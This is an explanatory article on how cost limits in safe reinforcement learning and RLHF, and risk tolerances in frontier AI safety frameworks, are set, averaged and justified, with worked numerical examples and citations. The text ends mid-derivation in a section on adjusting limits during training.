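# Who sets the violation budget: cost limits in AI training and risk tolerances in frontier safety frameworks

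## What a violation budget is and where one is set

A violation budget is the amount of unsafe behavior or risk that an AI developer permits, expressed as a number. Engineers training a model can set a cost limit, which caps the model's average score on some measure of harm, and then make the model as good at its job as the cap allows. Executives deciding whether to release a model or continue building a stronger one can set a risk tolerance, which caps the probability that the model leads to a specified disaster.

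For example, *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) trained Alpaca-7B, a small open language model, to give more helpful answers under a cost limit. A separate network scored each answer for harm, with positive scores for harmful answers and negative scores for harmless ones, and training had to keep the average score at or below the limit. The limit was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the second and third.

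Company policies on severe risk can be much less exact. Under principles it published in 2018, Google would go ahead with an AI application that carried a material risk of harm only if it believed that the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, count this as a very vague limit on risk. A numeric version, in the form they suggest, would forbid a system from adding more than Y percentage points to the likelihood that cybercriminals use it to do X dollars of damage, and whoever chooses X and Y would be setting a violation budget.

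Setting either the cost limit or the risk tolerance to zero is rarely workable. A chatbot that refuses every request gives no harmful answers, but it is useless. A company that releases a capable model accepts some added chance of misuse, even if it has not written that chance down.

### The constrained problem

Cost limits are used in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numeric reward and adjusts itself to get more reward. Researchers describe this setting as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of situations (states), a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The system's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. For a language model, the policy is the model itself, which chooses the next piece of text given the text so far. A *constrained*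 Markov decision process adds a cost for each step, separate from the reward, and a limit b on the total cost the policy may accumulate on average.

Write r and c for the reward and cost at each step. The two totals are then

J_R(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

J_C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

where E is the average over many runs and γ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later steps count for less. The training problem is to

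maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ b.

The budget b is measured in the same units as the cost. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduces a set of simulated robot tasks called Safety Gym. By default, a robot incurs a cost of 1 at each step where it does something unsafe, such as entering a hazard zone or knocking a vase, and 0 otherwise. In their experiments they add up the costs without discounting, so b is the number of unsafe steps that an average episode may contain. The chatbot incurs a cost once per answer, and its b is an average harm score with no natural unit.

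The formalism does not specify a value for b. Ray and colleagues call the threshold "a human-selected hyperparameter" and leave it out of their software because they think the system's designer should choose it. The limit also applies only to an average, so a robot with b = 10 could take no unsafe steps in nine episodes and a hundred in the tenth and still meet it. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, raises this problem for simulated driving, where a policy can stay within its expected budget and still behave unsafely in short bursts, and one bad maneuver is enough to cause a crash.

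### How training holds a model to the limit

Ordinary training maximizes a single quantity and has no place for a side condition. The usual remedy is to fold the limit into that quantity by means of a Lagrange multiplier, λ, a weight on cost that can never go below zero. With b for the limit, the form that Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give is

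max over π, min over λ ≥ 0, of J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − b).

For a fixed policy, the inner minimization finds the λ that makes the expression smallest. If the policy's average cost is over the limit, the bracket is positive, and raising λ lowers the expression without end, so this policy can never be the maximum. If the cost is under the limit, the bracket is negative, so the minimum is at λ = 0 and only the reward remains. Maximizing over policies therefore finds the highest reward among policies that meet the limit, which is the original problem.

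In practice nobody sends λ to infinity. Training alternates between a step for the model, toward higher reward minus λ times cost, and a step for λ. The simplest rule for λ, which Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, set out for constrained deep learning in general, is

new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C − b)),

with η a small step size. Take some illustrative numbers: b = 0, λ = 1 and η = 0.1. A batch of the chatbot's answers comes back with an average harm score of 2. That is 2 over the limit, so λ rises to 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.2. A one-point cut in average cost is now worth 1.2 points of reward to the model, where before it was worth 1, and the next training step leans harder toward safe answers. Suppose the following batch averages −1. The cost is now under the limit, λ falls to 1.2 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.1, and helpfulness regains some of its weight. Had the limit been −3, the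 same batch would have been 2 over budget and λ would have gone up to 1.4.

Dai and colleagues update the logarithm of λ rather than λ itself, which keeps λ above zero, and they base each update on a moving average of the harm scores.

If the model would stay under the limit without any pressure, λ drifts down toward zero and the limit has no effect. A limit is called a binding constraint when it changes the result because the model would otherwise exceed it. Ramirez and colleagues note that a λ that never stops growing is often a sign that the model cannot satisfy the constraint at all.

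The control is imperfect because λ responds to violations only after they have happened. On *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark of simulated agents that work from visual input, the standard Lagrangian method stayed close to its cost limit but did not meet it consistently, because the continual adjustment of λ made the cost fluctuate. A version that adjusted λ with a PID controller, a type of feedback controller used in cruise control, met the limits consistently and outperformed the other methods in most cases.

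### Picking the limit or picking the weight

Instead of using a moving multiplier, a developer can apply a fixed penalty by choosing a weight w at the start and training on J_R − w·J_C throughout. Andam and colleagues treat this as the same Lagrangian with λ frozen, and in the update rule above it is the case η = 0. The developer chooses the weight and finds out afterwards how much violation it produced, whereas with a limit the developer chooses the level of violation and the weight is found during training.

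OpenAI's 2019 announcement of the robot tasks, *Safety Gym*, illustrates this with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the designer sets the fine in advance and trips pay well enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. With a constraint, the designer instead sets the acceptable collision rate, and the fine rises until the car meets it.

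Nobody knows beforehand what level of violation a given weight will produce. Ray and colleagues observe that no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right trade-off before training starts. They warn that the system learns unsafe behavior if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too severe. Ramirez and colleagues tested 20 weights across six orders of magnitude on a small classification task, in which the model had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. The 14 smallest weights left the average at 54% or less, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. When they set 70% as a limit instead, 15 of 20 step sizes on the same grid hit it, with 84% accuracy against 74% for the penalty that came closest. They concede that a finer grid might well contain a weight that works. But each trial is a full training run, which takes a lot of compute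 for a large model.

On some problems, searching for the right penalty weight cannot work. Ramirez and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimize a loss of cos x while keeping a cost of sin x at or below 0.5. The constrained answer is x = π/6, where the cost is exactly 0.5. If we instead minimize cos x + w·sin x, every w below 1 gives x = π/2, where the cost is 1, double the limit. Every w above 1 gives x = 0, where the cost is 0 but the loss is at its maximum. The answer jumps from one end to the other as w passes 1, so no weight gives a cost of 0.5. The plain λ update used in constrained training also fails to converge on this example, but a damped version finds the answer. It is hard to know whether a given neural network has a trade-off of this shape, because finding out would require solving the constrained problem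 first.

The evidence for chatbots is thinner. Dai and colleagues compared their limit with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights favored one aim at the expense of the other, and even the moderate weights, 1 and 2, did worse than the limit when GPT-4 judged the results.

Visibility matters more than efficiency to anyone who has to hold a developer to a number. Outsiders can check whether a developer meets a stated limit, and relaxing that limit openly changes the problem. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning, and there is no stated level to compare the result against. In an example from Ramirez and colleagues, a language model that is supposed to give no unsafe responses ends up giving a few in return for a modest gain in helpfulness, without anyone having written down that trade.

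They do not want limits used everywhere, since a penalty better suits a soft preference or a proxy measure with no clear threshold. A model that meets a limit on its training data may also exceed it on new data, though so may a model trained with a penalty. Ray and colleagues address a more basic objection, that a limit is only as good as the cost it caps, so a badly designed cost function can produce an unsafe model that is well within budget. They reply that developers can learn costs from human judgments, as they already learn rewards, and that a prohibition on striking people should carry over from task to task better than a reward for assembling widgets. That may be so, but the objection stands, because b has no meaning apart from the cost it limits.

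### Risk tolerance, capability threshold and residual risk

A risk tolerance caps risk, which is much harder to measure. Koessler and colleagues, who mostly call it a risk threshold, define it as the maximum acceptable level of estimated risk, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. Older industries offer precedents. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would stop a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Both limits need a specified harm, probability and unit of exposure to be meaningful.

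Organizations enforce a tolerance by hand. They estimate the risk, compare it with the tolerance, add safety measures if the estimate is too high, and estimate again. This process resembles the λ update, but its input is far less reliable. Training calculates the cost from many scored answers, while an estimate of catastrophic risk has to rely on modeling and expert judgment, and Koessler and colleagues consider such estimates for AI still highly unreliable.

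AI companies have therefore turned to capability thresholds, which are easier to test. A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which a company must have additional safeguards in place. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, reports that the company's model Astra met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, and so requires stronger safeguards. This means OpenAI concluded that, given suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them, without a human directing the individual steps.

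That description contains no probability, amount of damage or time period, so it cannot serve as a tolerance. The same ability carries very different risks depending on how many people want to misuse it, how skilled they are and how well defenders have prepared, which is why Koessler and colleagues call capability an imperfect proxy for risk. They found in 2024 that companies setting capability thresholds mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely the harm was. Confusingly, OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds".

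Residual risk is the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, and it should be compared with the company's tolerance. Suppose a company will accept a yearly chance of one in 10,000 that its model contributes to a particular disaster. A new model crosses the capability threshold, and the company estimates the chance at one in 1,000 without safeguards. If the safeguards remove 95% of the risk, the residual risk is one in 20,000, which is within tolerance. If they remove only 80%, it is one in 5,000, twice what the company said it would accept. Knowing that the model crossed the threshold and that the company installed safeguards is therefore not enough to tell whether the risk is within tolerance. Koessler and colleagues accept capability thresholds as the main practical trigger for now, and recommend that companies use a risk tolerance to help decide where to set them.

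### What developers disclose about production training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, it says, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes OpenAI's own controls, which include sandboxing during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release.

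People read a safety case before a training run goes ahead, while a cost limit is part of what the run optimizes. A developer could have either one without the other, so safety documentation does not show whether a production model trains under a numeric cap. Dai and colleagues offer a hint about older practice. They cite Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, as a case where developers had to adjust the weights between reward and cost by hand, which makes it an example of a fixed penalty.

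The detailed evidence on cost limits comes mostly from academic work on small models and simulated robots. It is good evidence for how the mechanism behaves, but applying the measured amounts to a production model is extrapolation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents the Lagrangian method as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies a cost budget to robot-control models that practice inside a learned simulation. The language-model experiments are small and not fully independent of one another. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests a user-specified safety threshold on Pythia-70m, which has about a hundredth as many parameters as Alpaca-7B, and takes its helpfulness and harm scores from networks that Dai and colleagues' project had released.

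## Defining a violation and how violations are averaged

A cost limit caps an average of scores, so someone must first decide which answers score badly and which cases go into the average. Safe RLHF, the 2023 method that trained Alpaca-7B under such a limit, is a useful example because Dai and colleagues published their annotation rules, formulas and settings. Their decisions about scoring and averaging determined most of what the limit meant before they chose it.

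### What annotators count as harmful

Annotators first read a question together with the model's answer, and marked the pair as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The categories, which Dai and colleagues took from an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023), range from terrorism and child abuse to vulgar language, lying and political controversy. Every harmful answer gets a label of +1, however serious the harm, so an answer that helps a terrorist gets the same label as one that insults the user. A harmless answer gets −1. Annotators then ranked two answers to the same question, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

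The research team kept close control over these judgments. A data annotation firm assembled about 200 candidates, and 70 of them scored at least 90% on a test marked against the team's answers. The team wrote one guide to the harm categories and another to the rankings, because crowdworkers could find it hard to judge harmlessness separately from helpfulness. It checked at least 10% of every batch and accepted the batch if it agreed with at least 90% of the sample. It did not require full agreement, which would have cost too much and might have added more of the researchers' own biases. The labels therefore largely reflect the team's idea of harm.

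Even these annotators agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time. Dai and colleagues do not make clear whether this figure refers to the safe/unsafe labels or the rankings. If it refers to the rankings, guessing would have produced agreement about half the time, which means that many comparisons were close. Agreement fell to 61.65% when annotators gave one overall preference instead of judging helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

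People disagree about safety for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) distinguish mistakes in carrying out the task, real differences in values, and vague rules. A rule against offensive language, for example, may not specify whether an answer can quote such language to teach someone about it. Developers typically settle disagreements by majority vote, which hides the cause and can exclude minority views. Oesterling and colleagues instead fit a small, readable model to each annotator's labels to find which features of a text lead that person to call it unsafe. Using these models on human ratings of chatbot conversations, they found systematic differences between demographic groups in what they treated as a safety problem. Better wording cannot remove such differences,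 since clarifying a vague rule often means choosing whose values it will follow. In practice, the developer makes that choice when it writes the guidelines.

The same answer can get a different label under a different rubric. *CourtGuard* (2026) applied a rubric based on the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium, to PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset from the same project as Safe RLHF. Labels flipped mainly in borderline cases, where an answer presented facts neutrally but could still help someone do harm. If a developer retrained its cost model on the new labels, the measured cost of an unchanged chatbot could go up or down, and the same limit b would permit different behavior.

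### From labels to a score

Training needs a score for every new answer the chatbot writes, far more than people can label. Dai and colleagues therefore left the scoring to their harm-scoring network, the cost model, whose output is written C here. It learned from the rankings through the formula

P(answer 1 is more harmful than answer 2) = σ(C₁ − C₂), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Fitting the network to the rankings pushes the more harmful answer's score above the other answer's.

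Rankings alone don't determine which score marks the start of harm. If we add 10 to every score, the differences stay the same and the formula fits just as well. Dai and colleagues use the annotators' labels to set that point. They imagine an answer exactly on the border between safe and unsafe, give it a score of 0, and train the network to rank every answer labeled harmful above it and every answer labeled harmless below it.

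On test data, the sign of the cost model's score matched the annotators' label for 95.62% of answers in the first round of training, 84.54% in the second and 85.88% in the third. The drop coincided with a change in the prompts, which from the second round included questions designed to trick the language model into giving harmful answers. The cost model was less accurate at ranking, identifying the more harmful of two answers about three-quarters of the time in every round.

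Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that this way of fitting the model is flawed. When annotators compare two harmless answers, the ranking still pushes up the score of the worse one. With k answers to a question, there are k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels, so the rankings may outweigh the labels and give a safe answer a positive score. They report that this can happen with as few as five answers. The count overstates the problem, because Dai and colleagues' formula includes both answers' labels again for every pair, so the weight of the labels grows with the number of comparisons.

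Their examples of individual errors are more troubling. In one, a user writing a book asks how a character could realistically pick a lock, and the answer is that it cannot be done without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model scored this answer as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues blame the model's sensitivity to alarming keywords, and train their own cost model on safe/unsafe labels alone. They also widen the definition of harm to anything that could assist malicious use, whatever the user intends. Their model agreed with human safety judgments about 92% of the time. However, Dai and colleagues had tried using the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, and it reduced harm much less than their combined model did. The two groups used different data and definitions of harm, so it is hard to say which design is better.

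### From every answer to the average answer

The problem that Dai and colleagues first wrote down was strict. The chatbot should be as helpful as possible while C stays at or below 0 for every answer it might give to every question. They then gave up this condition because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to guarantee it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives much the same reason for working with an average, namely that a limit on every possible response is hard to solve for with neural networks. The condition that Safe RLHF actually enforces is

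E[C] + d ≤ 0,

where E[C] is the average score over questions and answers, and d is a number the developer picks.

The sign of d is easy to misread. Moving d to the right-hand side gives E[C] ≤ −d, so the cost limit is b = −d and a larger d makes it stricter. The limits in the three rounds correspond to d = 0, 3 and 3. Later papers mostly put the limit on the right-hand side. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, require the average cost to be at most C_limit, and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) uses τ in the same position. Pandit and colleagues keep the letter d but write E[C] ≤ d, so a larger d makes their limit looser. Copying d = 3 from the original paper into their formula would allow an average cost of +3 instead of −3.

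The average also depends on the mix of questions. Suppose a chatbot averages +4 on dangerous questions and −2 on ordinary ones. If a fifth of the questions are dangerous, its overall average is −0.8, which meets a limit of 0. If two fifths are dangerous, the average is +0.4, and the same chatbot exceeds the limit. Dai and colleagues adjusted the mix at the start of each round, so the limit of −3 used in both the second and third rounds did not necessarily require the same behavior each time.

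The training reduced the share of answers that crowdworkers judged harmful on an evaluation set from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B to 2.45% after the third round. The set consisted of questions written for the 14 harm categories, questions from public datasets and some of the researchers' own attacks, so neither figure estimates how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer.

The researchers limited only the average score. They measured the 2.45% of harmful answers after training and had not set it as a target. They describe d as a way to control the probability of harmful answers, but it does so only indirectly, and they give no formula for converting d into a percentage. They could have set a percentage directly by giving each harmful answer a cost of 1 and each harmless answer a cost of 0, since b would then be the permitted share of harmful answers. Safety Gym's default costs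 work this way. However, a 0-or-1 cost treats a mildly rude answer and a bomb recipe alike, whereas a graded score can rank them.

### Two models with the same average

An average can also hide harmful answers behind very safe ones. Take two chatbots that each answer the same ten questions:

| | Scores | Average cost | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −1 on all ten | −1 | 0 of 10 |
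| Model B | −2.5 on eight, +5 on two | −1 | 2 of 10 |

Both meet a limit of 0 and fail a limit of −3. The update rule for λ uses only the average, so it treats them identically. No choice of b can separate them, even though one never gives a harmful answer and the other gives one a fifth of the time.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. It happens because Safe RLHF gives harmless answers negative scores, so a very safe answer can offset a harmful one. In Safety Gym, the cost of a step is never below zero, so a robot that avoids a hazard can't use that to offset hitting a vase later.

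Trained models can meet a cost limit on average while many of their answers exceed it. Liu and colleagues measured the cost of several models on 2,000 questions, with five answers per question. The model from the first round of Safe RLHF averaged −11.64, well under a limit of 0, but with a spread of ±10.14, so many of its answers probably scored above zero. One of their own models averaged −0.58 with a spread of ±16.70. They judged it the best choice under a limit of 0 because it was more helpful than their other version and still met the constraint. If its scores are spread evenly around the average, nearly half of its answers count as harmful.

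Peng and colleagues counted the harmful answers. In their test, a Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, but the cost model still scored 9.42% of its answers above zero. On Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model, Safe RLHF averaged −6.92, and 23.26% of answers were above zero. They also began one training run with a model that already met the limit on average, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer because the constraint was already satisfied.

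A stricter b would reduce the number of harmful answers in most of these cases, but partly by making safe answers even safer, which helps no one. Researchers have therefore changed what the limit applies to.

### A test with a stated chance of failure

Training relies on an average cost estimated from a sample, so a model whose true average cost is over the limit can pass by chance. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, propose HC-RLHF, a method that limits the probability of this mistake. The user chooses the cost limit b, which they write as τ, and δ, the highest acceptable probability that the method returns a model whose true average cost is over the limit.

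HC-RLHF first splits the available prompts in two. It trains a candidate model on one part under a deliberately pessimistic constraint, which adds a margin to the measured average cost. The margin grows with the spread of the scores and with the confidence the user has asked for. The candidate then answers the prompts in the other part, which training has not touched, and the method calculates an upper bound on its true average:

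upper bound = sample average + t × s/√m.

Here, s is the standard deviation of the scores, m is the number of answers, and t comes from a standard statistical table and gets larger as δ gets smaller. The method returns the model if the bound is at or below b. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the user can go back to the original model or collect more data.

Suppose b = 0 and δ = 0.1, and a candidate's scores average −0.5 with a standard deviation of 10. With 400 test answers, the bound is −0.5 + 1.28 × 10/√400, or about +0.14, and the candidate fails. With 4,000 answers and the same average, the bound falls to about −0.30 and the candidate passes. To get a low failure probability, the user therefore needs more test data or a safer model.

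This design follows the Seldonian framework, which Thomas and colleagues published in 2019 for machine learning in general. A Seldonian algorithm lets its user define unsafe behavior through a function g, where any value above zero is unacceptable, and choose the probability δ. It must then satisfy

Pr(g(returned solution) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

In HC-RLHF, g is the average cost minus b. Returning no solution counts as safe, so the algorithm can always meet its guarantee. The user does not need to know the data distribution. They could also apply the same scheme to a fairness requirement by choosing a different g.

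In 30 trials on a small model with b = 0 and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that was over the limit. If its true failure rate were exactly 10%, 30 trials without a failure would happen about 4% of the time. The result therefore fits the guarantee, but it cannot show that the failure rate is far below 10%. In a second experiment on Llama3.2-3B, with limits of 0, −4, −7, −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed −9 and −12. Each result comes from a single trial, so the comparison is only suggestive.

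The parameter δ is the chance that the whole procedure approves a model it should have rejected, so δ = 0.1 does not mean that at most 10% of answers are harmful. The guarantee still concerns the average, so Model B passes once the test set is large enough. It also assumes that users will ask the kinds of questions in the test set, which is false if they rephrase harmful requests to get around the training.

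Dai and colleagues had used labels to set zero at the border of harm. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues trained their cost model on rankings alone, so their limit of 0 is a more or less arbitrary point on the scale. High confidence of being below it is therefore weak evidence of how many answers a person would call harmful.

### Limits on the whole distribution or its tail

Model B's problem lies in its worst answers, so one remedy is to limit the average over those answers alone. This average is a standard measure in finance, called conditional value at risk (CVaR). For the worst fifth of answers, CVaR is −1 for Model A and +5 for Model B, so a limit of 0 would rule out only Model B. The developer then has to choose what share of answers to average over, as well as the limit.

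*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) generalizes the idea in a method called RAD, which compares the new model with a reference model, normally the same model before safety training. RAD sorts each model's answers from lowest cost to highest and compares them rank by rank. Where the new model's cost is lower, the difference counts as an improvement, and where it is higher, the improvement is zero. The weighted average of the improvements across all ranks must be at least κ, a number the developer sets. The developer also chooses the weights, which can be equal for all ranks or larger for the highest-cost answers.

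The choice of weights can change which models the rule accepts. Suppose the reference model scores 0 on every answer. Model A improves by 1 at every rank, so with equal weights its total is 1. Model B improves by 2.5 at eight ranks out of ten and gets worse at the other two, which count as zero, so its total is 2. With κ = 2, the rule accepts Model B and rejects Model A, which is the opposite of what we want. If all the weight is on the worst fifth, Model A scores 1 and Model B scores 0. The paper's mathematical guarantee avoids this problem by requiring the new model to be no worse than the reference at any rank. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues say that training typically comes close to meeting this requirement as it converges.

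RAD with κ = 10 was tested on Qwen2.5-3B against Safe RLHF with a limit of −10. According to the cost model, 97% of answers were safe when RAD put the weight on the tail, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF and 55% before either kind of training. RAD with equal weights reached only 92%, so the gain seems to come from weighting the tail. The tail-weighted model was also less helpful than the Safe RLHF model. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini judged the tail-weighted model's answers less harmful 28.6% of the time and Safe RLHF's 24.9% of the time, with the rest tied. That gap is smaller than the variation between training runs.

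The researchers chose both κ and the weights in these experiments. They want practitioners to choose weights that suit the setting, with near-zero tolerance for harmful output in medicine, say, and more tolerance for a general assistant. Whoever deploys the model would then decide how much harm is acceptable. That decision would be expressed as the shape of a curve, which is harder for an outsider to interpret than a single limit.

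### Limits on each answer or action

Peng and colleagues return to the strict condition that Safe RLHF gave up, a score of at most 0 for every answer. To make training feasible, they replace each score C with max(C, 0), so a harmful answer keeps its score, while a harmless one counts as 0 and no longer lowers the average. Model A now averages 0 and Model B averages 1, and the average can be 0 only if no answer is harmful. The weight on cost rises with every violation, up to a cap, and never falls.

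On Alpaca-7B, this raised the share of answers at or below zero from 90.58% under Safe RLHF to 96.08%. On Llama3.2-3B, the share rose from 76.74% to 91.46%. Helpfulness, as scored by the reward model, rose slightly from the starting model in both cases but fell under Safe RLHF. Training and evaluation used the same cost model, which may inflate the safety figures. GPT-4, an independent judge given a mostly different set of questions, also rated the new Alpaca model safer than the Safe RLHF model, but it rated far fewer of their answers as safe (72.03% and 51.16%, respectively).

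Training thus approaches the goal of keeping every answer within the limit but does not reach it. Pandit and colleagues kept an average limit because they expect training against the single worst case to be brittle. In Peng and colleagues' method, nobody picks a separate value of b because the limit is always the zero of the cost model. The annotators and the people who wrote their guidelines set that zero, so in effect they also set the limit.

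For a system that acts in steps, a developer can enforce a limit while the system is running. Tomashevskiy does this for simulated driving with a shield, a program that checks each action before the car carries it out. The designer chooses a total cost B for a trip, where cost measures how close the car comes to other vehicles. At each step the shield works out

allowed cost = (B − cost so far) / (steps left).

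With B = 10 and 100 steps, the first action may have a cost of at most 0.1. If the car has used 8 of its budget by the halfway point, the limit for each remaining action is 0.04. The shield lowers the limit further in heavy or fast-changing traffic, by an amount the designer also chooses. When the driving policy proposes an action that exceeds the limit, the shield substitutes a safer one.

Across four driving tasks, adding a shield to a driving policy cut its average collision rate from 8.22% to 0.69%. The policy had not been trained under a cost limit, so the experiment does not show how much a shield adds to constrained training. The guarantee also depends on an accurate estimate of each action's cost and a safe alternative at every step. A car already boxed in at high speed may have no safe alternative.

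## How researchers choose the cost limit

After defining a cost and a way to average it, a developer still has to pick the limit b. Researchers give little justification for the values they use. Many copy the limit from earlier work or set it to zero because that keeps the mathematics simple. Others scale it to the task, let it change during training or infer it from human judgments.

### The limit of 25 in Safety Gym

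Many papers on simulated robots use a cost limit of 25. The number comes from the first experiments on Safety Gym, which OpenAI released in November 2019. Ray and colleagues write, "we set d = 25 for the expected cost limit", using d for b, but they give no reason. Their episodes lasted 1,000 steps, so a robot could behave unsafely in 2.5% of its steps on average.

In the same paper, Ray and colleagues argue that a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which reducing the cost further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer, and that the limit corresponds to this point. A limit of 25 seems unlikely to be such a point, because a robot that spends 10 steps in hazard zones is safer than one that spends 25 there, and one that spends none is safer still.

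Later researchers kept the limit of 25 and applied it more widely. *OmniSafe* (2023), a software library for this kind of research, uses it as the target for both navigation tasks and velocity tasks, where the cost comes from moving too fast. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 25 the benchmark's "native cost limit", although Ray and colleagues had deliberately left the limit out of their software. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (October 2026) also used it on ten tasks.

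A shared limit lets researchers compare algorithms across papers, which is a good reason to keep 25 in a benchmark. But meeting the limit doesn't show that a robot is safe enough to use.

A shared limit is also much stricter on some tasks than on others. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark with many of the same tasks, reports each algorithm's cost as a multiple of the limit. A standard algorithm trained with no constraint incurred a cost of 1.81 times the limit when a four-legged robot had to reach a goal, and 36.77 times on a running task. Meeting the limit therefore means cutting the unconstrained cost by about 45% on the first task and 97% on the second.

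### Zero as a default

Zero is a common limit in work on language models, but it doesn't always mean the same thing. Sometimes it is only a matter of notation, because any limit can be rewritten as zero. For example, requiring an average cost of at most 25 is the same as subtracting 25 from the cost and requiring an average of at most 0. The developer's choice of 25 is then part of the cost function, where a reader can easily miss it.

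In the first round of Safe RLHF, the limit was zero because the annotators' labels placed the border between harmless and harmful answers there. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) sets the limit to 0 "for simplicity", which is a weaker reason. The paper first applies this limit to every possible answer. Like Safe RLHF, it then applies it to the average across answers instead, and keeps the zero even though the new condition permits some harmful answers. Simplicity is a fair reason in a paper about an algorithm, where the zero is a placeholder, but a company using the method in a product would need a better one.

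*A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines a limit as hard if it equals the lowest cost that any run could have, and soft if it is higher. In Safety Gym, the lowest possible cost is 0, so a limit of 0 is hard and forbids every unsafe step. A chatbot's harm score can go well below 0, so the same limit is soft.

A hard limit of zero can make a robot too cautious to learn its task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025), robots trained with a limit of 0 on several tasks rarely failed, but they learned nothing about the task. The researchers raised the limit to 0.1 for their own method and the methods they compared it with. The robots' failure to learn is a good reason to abandon 0, but it doesn't explain why the researchers chose 0.1 rather than 0.01 or 0.5.

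### Scaling the limit to the task

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) explain why their limits vary by task. They allow a cost of 5 on running and walking tasks, 20 when a robot has to reach a goal, 35 when it has to push a box there, and 40 when it has to press the right button among moving obstacles. They argue that a single limit would be either too loose to have any effect on the easy tasks or too tight to meet on the hard ones, and they ran an experiment with a uniform limit to check this.

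This is a sound way to design an experiment, since researchers learn little about which algorithm is better from a limit that no robot would exceed or that none can meet. It would be a strange way to set a safety standard. The button-pressing robot is allowed twice as many collisions as the goal-reaching one only because collisions are harder to avoid in its task. A harder job might justify more risk if it were also more valuable, but then the higher limit would be based on the job's value.

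A developer could instead train a model without any limit, measure its cost and require, say, half of that. This at least ensures that the limit requires an improvement, but the unconstrained cost depends on how the model was trained. *OmniSafe* reports that, on a task where a simple robot has to reach a goal, a basic policy gradient method trained without a limit had an average cost of about 201, while another unconstrained method, TRPO, had a cost of about 46. Halving these costs would give limits of about 100 and 23. A developer could thus get a looser limit by choosing a model with a higher cost as its baseline.

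### Relaxing the limit when it costs too much

The limits discussed so far are fixed before training, but *Resilient Constrained Learning* (Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon, 2023) describes a method that adjusts the limit during training. The user starts with a nominal limit, which may turn out to be too strict or even impossible to meet, and sets a penalty for relaxing it. The training algorithm then searches for the point where the benefit of relaxing the limit further no longer outweighs the added penalty.

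Let u be the amount by which the limit is relaxed, P(u) the lowest loss the model can reach with that much relaxation, and h(u) the price. More relaxation lowers the loss but raises the price. At the chosen relaxation u\*, the two effects balance:

h′(u\*) = −P′(u\*) = λ(u\*).

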